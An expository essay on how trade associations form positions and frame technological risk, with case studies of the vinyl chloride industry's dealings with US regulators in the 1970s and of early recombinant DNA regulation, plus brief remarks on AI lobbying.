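# Trade Associations and the Public Framing of Technological Risk, from Robotics to Frontier AI

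## What trade associations do and how a risk is framed

A trade association is a membership body that represents the shared interests of companies in an industry and is funded mainly by them. Chemical makers, biotechnology firms, robot manufacturers and software companies all have them, and a large firm may belong to several. Associations pass information between members, run events, write voluntary standards and speak for the industry to governments and the public. When officials consider regulating a technology, the association's account of the risk is often among the first they receive.

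The IRS, the US federal tax authority, classifies trade associations as "business leagues". These are exempt from income tax if they work to improve conditions across a whole line of business, rather than for single firms or one brand, and if no private shareholder or individual takes a share of the earnings. A league may lobby, but it may have to either tell members how much of their dues went to lobbying or pay a tax on that amount. The IRS's *Membership composition* describes dues as the characteristic source of support, though a league may get more of its income from outside sources as long as its members' support remains meaningful.

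### How members agree a position

Associations usually charge some members higher dues than others. In *Who Governs the Business Association?*, Egerod, Libgober and Thieme (2026) found tiered dues at 87% of the roughly 1,000 US associations for which they had dues information. At the median association, the top rate was almost four times the bottom rate, and the gap was wider at associations with bigger budgets.

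Voting power is spread more evenly among members than dues are. Of the 112 sets of governing documents that the same researchers obtained, nearly half gave each member one vote, and about a tenth tied votes to size or payment. (They had asked for 328 sets, and the missing sets were not a random selection, so these shares show the range of practice, not how common each rule is.) But listed companies with a seat on an association's board had roughly eight times the assets of other listed companies in their industry, and were 25 percentage points more likely to lobby in their own name. After a company that lobbied joined a board, the association became more likely to lobby too, mainly where the new member was large and the board's membership changed slowly.

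Whoever controls a trade association's board can decide which firms count as the industry. In December 2017 the board of the Financial Services Roundtable, a leading US finance association, restricted membership to two payment networks and banks with at least $25 billion in assets. The change expelled 37 firms, including one led by the association's chairman-elect.

For *Lobbying by Trade Associations on EU Climate Policy*, Fagan-Watson, Elliott and Watson (2015) interviewed association staff, campaigners, investors and others about how trade associations work in Brussels. Member companies sit on a working group, staff circulate a draft, and the members negotiate the wording until they nearly all agree. One association prints a footnote naming any member that disagrees. The resulting positions tend to be broad, and a campaigner described them as often "least common denominator" points meant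 to stop something from happening. Big companies have the staff to attend the working groups. A former aide to a Member of the European Parliament said that at BUSINESSEUROPE, the general employers' federation, the companies most interested in an issue had the most influence, and on climate those were mainly heavy users of energy. The study rests on only ten interviews, and the association staff among them rejected the criticism, saying that everything they did came from the members.

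Still, there is reason to expect the members with the most to lose to set an association's position. A climate rule might threaten an oil company's whole business while barely affecting a software company, so the oil company sends people to every meeting. "For them it's existential," a former sustainability chief at a technology company told Meager (2024), in *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate*. The software company values the association's work on tax and data privacy and sees no point in a fight. Meager reports that at least 37 companies had publicly disagreed with their associations on climate policy but remained members. *Breaking ranks*, a study of oil and gas companies' positions on US methane rules, adds that firms expect to need their allies again on other issues and in later rounds, which discourages open dissent.

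Some members may also like having their association deliver an unpopular message for them, as Toenshoff (2026) argues in *Collective irresponsibility*. When the EU debated stricter exhaust limits in 2020, Volkswagen made no public statement and worked through the European and German carmakers' associations. A year later, it lobbied in its own name on a climate question where its electric-car plans put it on the popular side. Toenshoff looked for the same pattern in lobbying scores for more than 450 large companies. Member firms that sell to consumers stayed silent about a third of the time when an association took a strongly anti-climate position, compared with about 4% of the time when it took a strongly pro-climate one. These are correlations, but a survey experiment in four EU countries supports the mechanism. People said they would buy less from a company that had lobbied against climate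 policy, and reacted much less when an industry association had done so.

*Economic globalization and the fracturing of business interest representation* (2023) argues, by contrast, that associations tend to moderate firms' positions because they consider long-term stability and the interests of business as a whole. Both views could be right, since the need for agreement may soften the most extreme member's demands while the most exposed members still choose the direction. Associations also sometimes argue for regulation. EURELECTRIC, the European electricity industry's association, supported an EU target of cutting emissions by at least 40% by 2030. After the US elections of November 2026, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

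### Associations and their neighbours

Other bodies take part in the same debates, and it is easy to mistake them for trade associations.

A company speaks only for itself, though it sometimes has more money than an association. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Companies can also contradict their associations. California's chamber of commerce fought the state's climate disclosure bill, while Salesforce, Microsoft and Google, all members, backed it. With AI, it is not obvious which companies count as the industry, since JPMorgan, GM and Pfizer want the businesses that use AI to have a bigger say in policy, according to *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026).

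The Frontier Model Forum is a harder case. Its members develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It has the same tax status as a trade association, is funded by members' fees and answers to a board of their representatives. But its *Our mission* states that it does not lobby. It is a technical body that works on safety practices, research and information sharing, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. Its documents may well influence what regulators come to regard as normal practice, but there is usually no request for a law that can be compared with the result.

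Campaign groups such as Public Citizen, a US consumer organisation, represent a cause, not an industry. They produce much of the published evidence about trade associations, and they have their own stake because alarming findings help them recruit and raise money. Election funds exist to help candidates win or lose. A super PAC, one type of US election fund, can take unlimited sums from companies if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. Its advertisements do not have to mention the technology, so they may contain no claim about risk to check.

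### Channels of influence

The most formal route in the United States is notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and must consider them before it issues the final version. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, so a long technical comment may be meant both to persuade the agency and to prepare for a lawsuit. A request for information comes earlier, often before anyone has drafted a rule, when officials may still be deciding whether there is a problem.

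A trade association's own rules limit what its witnesses may say at legislative committee hearings. Egerod and colleagues recount that in 1962 the board of the US Chamber of Commerce had to pass an emergency resolution before the Chamber's representatives could testify for President Kennedy's trade bill. The resolution bound the Chamber only until its next annual meeting.

The European Commission holds public consultations and publishes the replies. Fagan-Watson and colleagues used the replies to two consultations, on climate and energy targets and on the carbon market, to compare what associations asked for. Their interviewees also described less visible lobbying through early briefings for officials, dinners between chief executives and Commissioners, and offers of technical help. One campaigner said that opportunities to lobby increased as the details became more technical.

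Associations also write technical standards. *The “Voice of Industry”*, an essay on research into trade associations, says they often act as informal regulators by setting voluntary rules for their members. If a law later refers to such a standard, the people who wrote it have in effect written part of the law.

When persuasion fails, trade associations sue. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, quickly brought legal complaints against a climate disclosure rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Associations also advertise, to voters as much as to officials. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Business Lobby Group Pushes Oil and Gas Industry Agenda on Climate* cites a study that estimated that US associations active on climate change spent $3.4 billion on lobbying, advertising and political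 contributions over a decade. Outsiders cannot trace that money to particular member companies.

Research on how industries describe risk relies heavily on public channels such as comments, testimony and advertisements, because these leave a written record, unlike most dinners. People using these channels know that others are listening.

### Frames

In the standard account, *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make ...", that is, easier to notice and remember. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy.

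Suppose a warehouse robot crushes a worker's hand. The manufacturers' association says that the worker was untrained, the employer skipped the instructions, and better training is needed. The union says that the machine was running too fast, the company was pushing for more output, and the law should limit the machine's speed. Neither has to say anything false, but each leaves out what the other stresses, and Entman holds that what a speaker omits can matter as much as what the speaker includes.

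Entman illustrates the power of framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was worded as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When the same option was worded as "400 people will die", 22% did. Frames in disputes over regulation usually differ in the facts they include as well as in wording, and those facts can be checked. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced any reader.

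Skilled lobbyists present what is good for their employer as good for everyone. *Political Public Relations and Strategic Framing* (Dan, Ihlen and Raknes, 2019) cites research that found this in disputes as different as railway privatisation and palm oil. Eight frames cover most of what industries have argued about risky technologies. Two of the examples below come from *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a Public Citizen report that found more than a quarter of all US federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025. Examples without a source are invented.

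| Frame | The argument | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Harm has not been shown well enough to justify a rule. | A chemical association says that studies in rats do not establish a danger to factory workers. |
| Cost | A rule would destroy jobs, firms or investment. | Energy-intensive industries told the EU that climate policy was driving new factories abroad (Fagan-Watson and colleagues). |
| Benefit | The technology's benefits outweigh its risks or would be lost under regulation. | Oil and gas producers argued that shale gas could diversify Europe's energy supply (Fagan-Watson and colleagues). |
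| Existing law | Current laws already cover the risk. | A robotics association says that product liability law already deals with injuries. |
| Self-regulation | Industry codes and standards make binding rules unnecessary or premature. | The Business Roundtable opposed the SEC's rule while praising its members' voluntary climate disclosures (Meager). |
| Uniformity | One national or international rule should replace many differing ones. | A software association asks Congress for a single AI law in place of fifty state laws. |
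| Rivalry | Regulation would hand the lead to a foreign competitor. | The AI Infrastructure Coalition describes its work as strengthening the US in a race against China, a premise that makes any delay look dangerous (Tanglis and O'Grady). |
| Catastrophe | The technology could cause disaster on a very large scale and needs rules aimed at that. | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that made the risk of extinction from AI a global priority (Tanglis and O'Grady). |

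The catastrophe frame is unusual because it is used to argue for rules. The uniformity frame can support or oppose rules, depending on how strict the single rule would be. A letter may combine several frames. Cost and rivalry appear together especially often, in the argument that the jobs a rule destroys at home will reappear abroad.

### Accuracy, success and outcomes

The claims within a frame are usually true or false, though the frame itself is neither. Each claim can be judged on accuracy, meaning whether events or later evidence bore it out, and on success, meaning whether the outcome matched what the association had asked for. A claim can meet one of these tests and fail the other. For example, an association might argue that a solvent does not cause cancer at the levels workers breathe in, and ask an agency to drop a proposed exposure limit. The agency could drop the limit even if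 later studies showed that the solvent does cause cancer at those levels.

| | The agency drops the limit | The agency adopts the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Later studies find no extra cancer** | A true claim wins | A true claim loses |
| **Later studies find extra cancer** | A false claim wins | A false claim loses |

Predictions are harder to place in this table than claims about existing harm. If an association forecasts that a rule will close fifty factories and the government abandons the rule, the forecast can be tested only against the effects of a similar rule elsewhere. So the record on accuracy comes disproportionately from forecasts that failed to stop a rule.

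Political scientists call the match between what an association requests and what it gets "preference attainment", but a match does not prove influence. Legislators may have already wanted the same thing, and an association may open with a demand it never expects to win. Comparing requests with results also doesn't show whether the association believed what it said, which generally takes internal documents to establish.

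A government may adopt a rule as proposed, or first weaken it by narrowing its scope or softening its duties. The SEC had already weakened its climate rule before the lawsuits came. A government may also delay a rule, keeping the text but moving the date. A legislature may displace it by preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Under floor preemption, stricter state laws survive. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an updated bill called the FRONTIER Act would set such a floor for AI. An association that wanted one national standard would then get only part of what it asked for. Finally, the government may not adopt the rule at all. A single proposal can go through several of these outcomes in turn, and which of them counts as a success depends on what the association requested. EURELECTRIC, for example, got what it asked for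 when EU leaders adopted the 40% target in 2014.

When an industry repeatedly gets its way on regulation, it may be accused of regulatory capture, which means using its influence to steer regulation towards its own interest and away from the public's. Capture can involve more rules as well as fewer. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out of the market, so a call for strict rules from established firms deserves the same scrutiny as a call for none. Showing capture requires evidence that the rule moved towards the industry's interest, that the public is worse off for it, and that the industry's influence was the cause. An association that wins with a true claim may have improved the rule. Egerod and colleagues note that scholars have often been too quick to diagnose capture.

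## Chemicals: public claims compared with internal records

In 1962 the biologist Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, which argued that pesticides such as DDT were killing wildlife and might be harming people. The pesticide makers' association responded with a publicity campaign promoting the benefits of its members' products. The manufacturer Monsanto published a parody in which insects overrun a United States without pesticides. This benefit frame was a response to a proposal to end all use of insecticides, which Carson had written that she did not want. President Kennedy's science advisers largely supported her in 1963, and in 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most uses of DDT.

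Both sides of that argument made their case in print. Companies' private communications are harder to obtain, but a lawsuit brought out letters, minutes and memos about vinyl chloride. Markowitz and Rosner used them in their 2002 history, *Deceit and Denial*, to argue that the industry had deceived the public. Readers can now compare many of the same papers with what the industry's associations told officials in the same months.

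### What the companies knew

Vinyl chloride is a gas that manufacturers turn into PVC, the plastic in pipes, flooring and cable insulation. In the early 1970s about 1,500 Americans worked in plants that made the gas, about 5,000 in plants that turned it into PVC, and hundreds of thousands in factories that shaped the plastic into products. The legal limit for vinyl chloride in workplace air was 500 parts per million (ppm).

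Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice, later heard the industry's appeal against a stricter limit. *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (Clark, 1975) lists the warnings, beginning with a 1949 Soviet study that found liver damage in 15 of 45 workers. That study is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as *Worker Exposure to Vinyl Chloride in Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride Production* (Jones, 1977) points out, its author thought the workers' main exposure was to a different chemical. The next warning had stronger support. In 1958 and 1959, scientists at Dow Chemical found liver changes in rats and rabbits at 100 ppm. Dow recommended a limit of 50 ppm in 1961, but the industry stayed at 500 ppm.

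In the 1960s, some workers who cleaned PVC reactors were losing bone from their fingertips, and the Manufacturing Chemists Association (MCA), now the American Chemistry Council, paid the University of Michigan to find out why. Soffritti, Sass and colleagues recount in *Vinyl chloride*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, that in 1969 the researchers advised enough ventilation to keep vinyl chloride below 50 ppm. The MCA's health committee voted seven to three against accepting the report as written. It accepted a version that called the cause of the disease unknown and treated 50 ppm as a sign of adequate ventilation. The companies replied that the Michigan study contained no data to support the 50 ppm figure.

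In 1970 an Italian doctor, P. L. Viola, reported tumours in rats that had breathed vinyl chloride at 30,000 ppm, sixty times the workplace limit. He cautioned against drawing conclusions about people. European producers helped pay for another Italian scientist, Cesare Maltoni, to test lower doses. According to Soffritti and colleagues, Dow and other American manufacturers signed an agreement in 1972 to keep Maltoni's results confidential, and heard them that November at the MCA's headquarters in Washington. Animals were developing liver and kidney cancers at 250 ppm, half the legal workplace limit. A representative of the British company ICI insisted that everyone clear the tables of note paper before he would discuss the European work.

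### What the association told officials

In January 1973 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US research agency for workplace health, published a request for information about the hazards of 23 substances, including vinyl chloride. The MCA replied in March with the text of its recommended warning label. NIOSH's director, Marcus Key, complained in a June 1974 letter to the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* that the reply had not mentioned any toxic effects on animals or workers.

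The companies' technical group met in May 1973 to plan a presentation to NIOSH. The best record of the discussion is an internal Union Carbide memo, Wheeler (1973), *Manufacturing Chemists Association Vinyl Chloride Research Projects*. Wheeler told his colleagues that one argument for going to NIOSH was that a letter the MCA had sent to company executives "could be construed as evidence of an illegal conspiracy by industry" if nobody gave the information to the public or at least to the government. The chairman, a Dow scientist, pressed the European companies' representative hard for permission to use their interim results, but reluctantly agreed to wait until July.

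Wheeler also listed what the group had left out of the presentation:

- A small Dow study had found 8 cancers among exposed workers and 4.2 in the comparison group.
- Some companies sold vinyl chloride as a propellant for aerosol cans. Union Carbide and another firm, Allied, insisted on removing this, on the ground that it was a minor use and hardly a worker-exposure problem, except for beauticians and the people who filled the cans.
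- An earlier draft had recommended a limit of 50 ppm. The group feared that the government would divide any such figure by ten, and Union Carbide said that no resin plant could operate at 5 ppm.

The meeting with NIOSH took place on 17 July 1973. George Best of the MCA wrote confidential notes on it, which he sent to the companies three days later (Best (1973), *Vinyl Chloride Research Program*). ICI's David Duffield told the officials that a thorough examination of his company's employees had shown no sign of danger. He said that the European tests had produced some tumours in rats but were unfinished. When a NIOSH scientist asked about doses, he gave 250 ppm as the lowest level at which tumours had appeared. There is nothing in the notes about the liver, and nothing about Maltoni. (Aerosols came up anyway, because another NIOSH scientist had received a puzzling phone call about them.)

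Soffritti and colleagues, citing Markowitz and Rosner, write that the industry did not mention the cancers at 250 ppm at this meeting. Best's notes contradict them, and he had little reason to invent the exchange in a confidential letter to people whose colleagues had attended. The notes are consistent with Key (1974), *NIOSH Testimony by M. M. Key, August 21, 1974*, in which Key told a Senate subcommittee that his agency had heard about European studies that summer, but not that they had produced liver cancers. The officials therefore probably learned that cancers had occurred at 250 ppm, but not that they were in the liver.

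Maltoni's animals were developing angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer so rare, affecting only 20 to 30 Americans a year, that a doctor who knew what to look for might have recognised a single case as a warning. *Carcinogenic, Mutagenic and Teratogenic Risks Associated with Vinyl Chloride* (Infante, Wagoner and Waxweiler, 1976) notes that scientists had seen this tumour in animals before anyone linked it to workers. Maltoni had presented early results at a conference in Bologna in April 1973, so the findings were not entirely secret, but regulators do not seem to have noticed.

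### The deaths and the hearings

On 22 January 1974 the manufacturer B. F. Goodrich told NIOSH that three men who had worked at its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma. The plant's physician had made the connection. That day, according to Key, the MCA told NIOSH about Maltoni's findings for the first time. Other companies then checked their own records, and Clark counted 13 deaths in all.

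The silence between November 1972 and January 1974 probably did not cause the deaths that companies reported in 1974. These cancers take many years to develop, and the first Louisville victim had worked at the plant for 15 years before he died in 1971. The earlier decision to keep the limit at 500 ppm is a more plausible cause. The silence could still have added to later deaths, since workers kept breathing the gas under the old limit for those 14 months.

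The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) imposed an emergency workplace limit of 50 ppm on 5 April. Four days later a laboratory working for the Manufacturing Chemists Association (MCA) reported angiosarcoma in mice at that level. This time the association told the government at once. The MCA's *Report on Conference with Industrial BIOTEST Laboratories, April 15, 1974* (1974) records that company staff and federal scientists heard the interim results together within a week. In May OSHA proposed allowing no detectable exposure.

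The Society of the Plastics Industry (SPI), a trade association made up mostly of plastics processors, said that none of its members could operate under the work standard NIOSH had recommended. The MCA called any limit below 50 ppm "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry". Both statements appear in the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*, which does not identify the original documents, but newspapers reported much the same from the hearings that June. *Vinyl Chloride Coasts On Safety Seen High* (Rolman, 1974) reports that a vice president of Tenneco, another manufacturer, called the proposal "unrealistic and impossible". SPI's lawyer added the doubt frame, calling much of the science inconclusive and warning against "mere suspicions".

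The industry also forecast the loss of 2.2 million jobs, which Rolman reported as the number that would go if vinyl chloride fabrication shut down altogether. The forecast therefore depended on the claim that the limit was impossible to meet. A labour leader called the forecast blackmail. The Labor Department's draft study found no evidence that the rule would end production, although it expected that some marginal plants might need loans. Meanwhile the industry proposed its own limits, starting at 40 ppm in PVC plants and 25 ppm in plants that made the gas, and falling over the next few years. Even the starting limits were below the level that the MCA had equated with liquidation.

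The internal record suggests that the associations were not lying, or at least not entirely, about what their members could do. When the technical group met privately in May 1973, with no audience to persuade, its members generally agreed that PVC makers could not yet keep to 50 ppm. The associations said roughly the same in public a year later. This suggests that they were sincerely mistaken about feasibility, or perhaps that their engineers had never had to look very hard for a solution. However, the same papers show that people chose what to leave out about the animal studies.

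### One part per million

OSHA's final rule, issued in October 1974, set an average limit of 1 ppm over an eight-hour shift and allowed peaks of up to 5 ppm for no more than 15 minutes. Companies had to use engineering controls as far as feasible and give workers respirators where the controls fell short. OSHA conceded that plants would not reach 1 ppm for every job in the near future, but expected them to eventually reach it for most jobs most of the time.

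SPI and several manufacturers sued, arguing that the evidence did not show a need for a 1 ppm limit and that the limit was technically and economically infeasible. The first argument had some merit, because no expert could say whether low exposures were safe. Clark counted this uncertainty against them, because nobody could name a safe level, the MCA's own study had found fatal tumours at 50 ppm, and the law required OSHA to protect workers even when the science was incomplete. SPI's doubts about the evidence also weakened later. In 1980 its lawyers circulated a draft submission, Keller and Heckman's *SPI-PVC Safety Group* (1980), which accepted that Maltoni had "clearly shown" more tumours in animals at 10 ppm and above.

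The companies based their feasibility argument on a report by Foster D. Snell, a consultancy the Labor Department had hired. Snell thought that PVC plants could not reliably get below an average of 10 to 15 ppm. But it drew mainly on visits to plants and companies, so its report was not a fully independent check on the industry's view. Clark wrote that the companies "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". He noted that the industry had made similar predictions about the emergency limit, and that Goodrich had then cut average exposure in several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm within months.

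The court upheld the rule on 28 January 1975 and accused the industry of "continued procrastination". Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* said the opinion dealt "almost cursorily" with whether companies could comply, and warned of serious economic effects. That was a fair criticism at the time, because the judges were relying on technology, some of which did not yet exist. The litigation gave the industry a three-month delay, to April 1975.

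Twenty years later, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, compared the forecasts with what happened. Its report, *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), found that the industry had reached full compliance within 18 months.

| | Before the rule | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasibility** | Industry and OSHA's consultant called 1 ppm infeasible | Full compliance within 18 months |
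| **Cost** | About $1 billion, estimated by OSHA's consultant | $228–278 million, from a survey of companies |
| **Output** | Closure of most plants, in the industry's arguments | A modest loss of production capacity |

Companies mostly did what OSHA had expected: they sealed leaks, improved ventilation, redesigned reactors and automated the work. Nobody had predicted a new "stripping" process, which came into commercial use within a year and improved production while it cut exposure. The Office of Technology Assessment found little evidence of financial strain. (Since the rule allowed respirators, compliance did not mean that the air everywhere had reached 1 ppm.)

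Soffritti and colleagues make the error look much larger by comparing the $278 million with industry warnings of up to $90 billion and two million jobs. If those warnings described the whole industry shutting down, as the 1974 press report of the jobs forecast suggests, they were not estimates of compliance costs. The consultant's $1 billion is the fairer comparison, and it was still about four times too high. The case is also famous, and the office included it partly because someone had already studied it, so it is weak evidence of how far off such forecasts usually are.

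### What the archive adds, and what its critics object to

Much of the story was public by 1975. Clark drew on a chronology from the MCA's own press release and already knew that the companies had kept the European results confidential. The files mostly add the reasoning. They show why the 50 ppm recommendation was dropped from the presentation, which firms wanted aerosols left out, and that participants worried about how their silence would look.

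According to The Nation's *Cancer, Chemicals and History*, Billy Baggett, a lawyer in Lake Charles, Louisiana, represented the widow of a chemical worker who had died of angiosarcoma. He sued thirty companies and the association for conspiracy, and they sent him hundreds of thousands of documents, apparently in the hope of overwhelming him. Markowitz and Rosner visited the collection in 1993. They concluded that by 1973 the industry knew that vinyl chloride caused cancer in animals at low doses, and hid this from the public and from regulators. Markowitz told PBS that the companies were determined to keep the story quiet "for as long as possible".

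When Markowitz became an expert witness for another sick worker, the chemical companies hired their own historian, Philip Scranton of Rutgers University, who wrote a 41-page critique accusing Markowitz of breaking the profession's ethical standards. The companies also subpoenaed five scholars who had recommended the book for publication. Scranton complained that Markowitz had suggested some of the book's reviewers and knew who they were, but this has no bearing on whether Markowitz interpreted the documents correctly. Publishers often ask authors to suggest reviewers, and this manuscript went through eight reviewers and a two-day conference. The American Historical Association's vice president for research said he saw no violation of its standards.

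Scranton's other objections deserve more attention than they get in The Nation, which plainly sides with the two historians. He argued that the book refers to "the industry" when there were only individual companies. The historians replied that the companies had formed an association that claimed to speak for the industry, which is a good answer for joint decisions such as the presentation to NIOSH. But the term can hide real differences between companies. Dow had recommended 50 ppm in 1961 and its scientist pushed for disclosure in 1973, while Union Carbide wanted material taken out. Scranton also alleged selective quotation. The book's main chapter on vinyl chloride is titled "Evidence of an Illegal Conspiracy by Industry", which drops Wheeler's "could be construed as". Wheeler was reporting a worry about appearances and a reason to talk to the government, and the omission makes his words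 read more like a confession.

The companies' successors have continued to dispute the science. Sass, Castleman and Wallinga (2005), in *Vinyl Chloride*, accused the EPA of relying on industry help for a review that played down cancers outside the liver and cut the chemical's estimated potency to a tenth of the previous figure. Price (2005), in *Vinyl Chloride and U.S. EPA Research*, replied for the American Chemistry Council that Sass et al. had ignored seven recent studies and that the evidence on other cancers was weak, though neither side still disputes that vinyl chloride causes liver cancer.

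### What archives cannot show

An archive of this kind holds documents that plaintiffs' lawyers requested and that companies had kept and were willing or obliged to hand over. ToxicDocs, the public database that grew out of the two historians' work, has more than 15 million pages on silica, lead, vinyl chloride and asbestos, according to John Jay College, where Markowitz teaches. These substances injured people and led to lawsuits. An association that investigated a suspected hazard, told the regulator everything and turned out to be right would give nobody a reason to sue, and its files would stay private. Historians therefore cannot use such collections to estimate how often associations mislead officials.

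Even within a single case, the record has gaps, some of them deliberate, as with the cleared tables of November 1972. Other exchanges took place by telephone, and lawyers can usually withhold their advice to clients. The record's size is also a problem, because anyone who searches millions of pages for damaging sentences will find some.

The people who read the files are usually on one side of the dispute too. Rosner and Markowitz (2009) discuss this openly in *The Trials and Tribulations of Two Historians*. They quote David Rothman, a historian who has also testified, as saying that a trial narrows the questions a historian can ask. They answer that the same is true of doctors and other experts, and that judges and juries can assess how well the record supports a witness. For everyone else, the best protection is that the documents are online, so a reader can check the claim about 250 ppm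 against Best's notes in a few minutes.

### From opposing a chemicals law to supporting one

During the vinyl chloride case, Congress was debating a general law on chemicals. The MCA opposed early versions, above all the proposal to require government approval before a company could sell a new chemical. It eventually accepted a narrower bill, which became the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Under the act, a manufacturer had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but did not routinely have to test it first. About 62,000 chemicals already in use stayed on the market. To restrict one of them, the EPA had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. In 1991 a federal court found that the agency had not met this standard for asbestos and threw out most of its ban.

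For about three decades the association used the existing-law frame, defending the act as adequate. From 1988 it could also cite its own safety code, Responsible Care. The position changed in 2009, when the American Chemistry Council published principles for modernising the act. By then several states had begun to restrict chemicals such as bisphenol A and certain flame retardants, and more bills were on the way. Companies faced different rules in different states, and a stronger federal law could override those rules.

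Congress passed the reform in 2016 with large majorities in both parties and the council's support. It gave both the council and advocates of a stronger EPA much of what they wanted. The EPA now had to evaluate existing chemicals for safety, without regard to cost, and to decide on each new one before it went on sale. It no longer had to prefer the least burdensome remedy. In return, the law limited what states could do. Once the EPA restricts a chemical, or finds that it poses no unreasonable risk, states generally cannot impose new restrictions for the same risks and uses, and some must wait while the agency is still studying it. This goes further than floor preemption, although Congress protected many older state rules.

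Preemption is probably much of the reason the council changed its mind. The timing and the effort it put into that part of the bill are consistent with this. But the council also said that the public had lost confidence in the old system, which was true and bad for business. Nobody has opened the council's files from these years as Baggett's lawsuit opened those from the 1970s, so outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

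The council has since returned to Congress to ask for changes. It mainly complains that the EPA takes too long to review new chemicals, often well beyond the 90 days the law allows, and that this drives innovation to other countries. This argument relies on the cost and rivalry frames. The EPA's power to charge companies for reviews was due to expire at the end of September 2026, which gave Congress an occasion to reopen the law. A House subcommittee held a hearing on it in January 2025, and a year later Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published a draft bill to speed up approvals and narrow what the agency must consider. In September 2025, the EPA also proposed judging risk separately for each use of a chemical, as the council had urged, instead of for the chemical as a whole. Environmental groups say that such changes would undo much of the 2016 bargain. The delays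 are real and can be checked against the EPA's own figures. It is harder to establish whether they come from the law's requirements or from a staff shortage, and the remedy depends on which is the cause.

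## Biotechnology: how legislators and regulators answered the industry's case

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and splice it into another. The technique, known as recombinant DNA, can move genes between species that would never interbreed. Companies that used it later argued that governments should regulate the product, not the process, meaning that officials should consider what a new microbe or plant does and ignore how somebody made it. For example, two kinds of maize might survive the same weedkiller. A breeder made one by treating seeds with a chemical that causes mutations and keeping the plants that survived spraying. A company made the other by inserting a bacterial gene. Under the companies' argument, the law should treat the two plants alike if they behave alike.

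A reasonable reply is that genetic engineers can make combinations that breeders cannot, so the process is a rough sign that a product may be unfamiliar. A law can also use the process only to decide which products need review, and then judge each one by its traits. Most countries consider both process and traits, and the dispute is mainly over which products must be reviewed at all.

### Asilomar and the bills that failed

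Scientists who worked with recombinant DNA were the first to apply the catastrophe frame to it. They feared that a gut bacterium might pick up genes from a tumour virus, or resistance to antibiotics, and escape. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and other leading researchers publicly asked their colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to agree on how work could resume. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) lists 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. The biologists included a few from General Electric, Merck, Roche and Searle, because the organisers expected industry to handle the largest volumes one day. The meeting recommended stricter containment for riskier experiments, bacteria bred to die outside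 the laboratory, and a halt to the most dangerous work.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. Scientists who broke them could lose their grants, but this penalty did not apply to companies that funded their own research. Members of Congress tried to close this gap. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, none of which became law.

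The arguments over the failed bills were about who would enforce the safety standards and whether cities and states could set stricter ones. Zimmerman (1978), a House committee aide, wrote in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that everyone expected the standards to be the NIH guidelines, so the standards themselves were not why the bills failed. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a new national commission to enforce them and would have let local governments set stricter ones. The House bills gave enforcement to the health department and allowed a stricter local rule only where health or the environment required it.

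Universities lobbied hard on local rules. Harvard had an immediate reason because the city of Cambridge had stopped some of its research for seven months in 1976 and 1977. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, published in Harvard's student newspaper, reported that Harvard and two other universities formed Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 campuses. A committee chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill, but staff said the draft contained procedural errors, and another congressman wrote a replacement. The American Society for Microbiology pressed Congress to leave any new powers with the health department, and 137 of the 160 scientists at a 1977 conference signed a letter calling the hazards exaggerated.

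Companies played a smaller part. In July 1977 the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* estimated that fewer than a dozen were doing recombinant DNA research or had definite plans to start. Drug firms told the magazine that they already followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily and could meet federal rules more easily than universities could because they had dealt with regulators for years. They worried mainly that outsiders on review committees would learn their plans and endanger their patents. A research director at Abbott Laboratories gave an early version of the product argument: "I'd much rather work with recombinant DNA than with a known infectious agent." A copy of the article is in a file with a letter from Fornell (1977), a patent administrator at the University of Minnesota, who asked a federal official to keep him informed "so that we can do our lobbying bit".

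Most of the visible lobbying therefore came from universities and scientists, though the surviving accounts are not complete enough to give exact shares, and companies may have said more in private. The scientists had their own stake in the outcome. Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) describes biomedical research as an "affected industry" in its own right, and scientists and companies already overlapped. Herbert Boyer, who had signed Berg's 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

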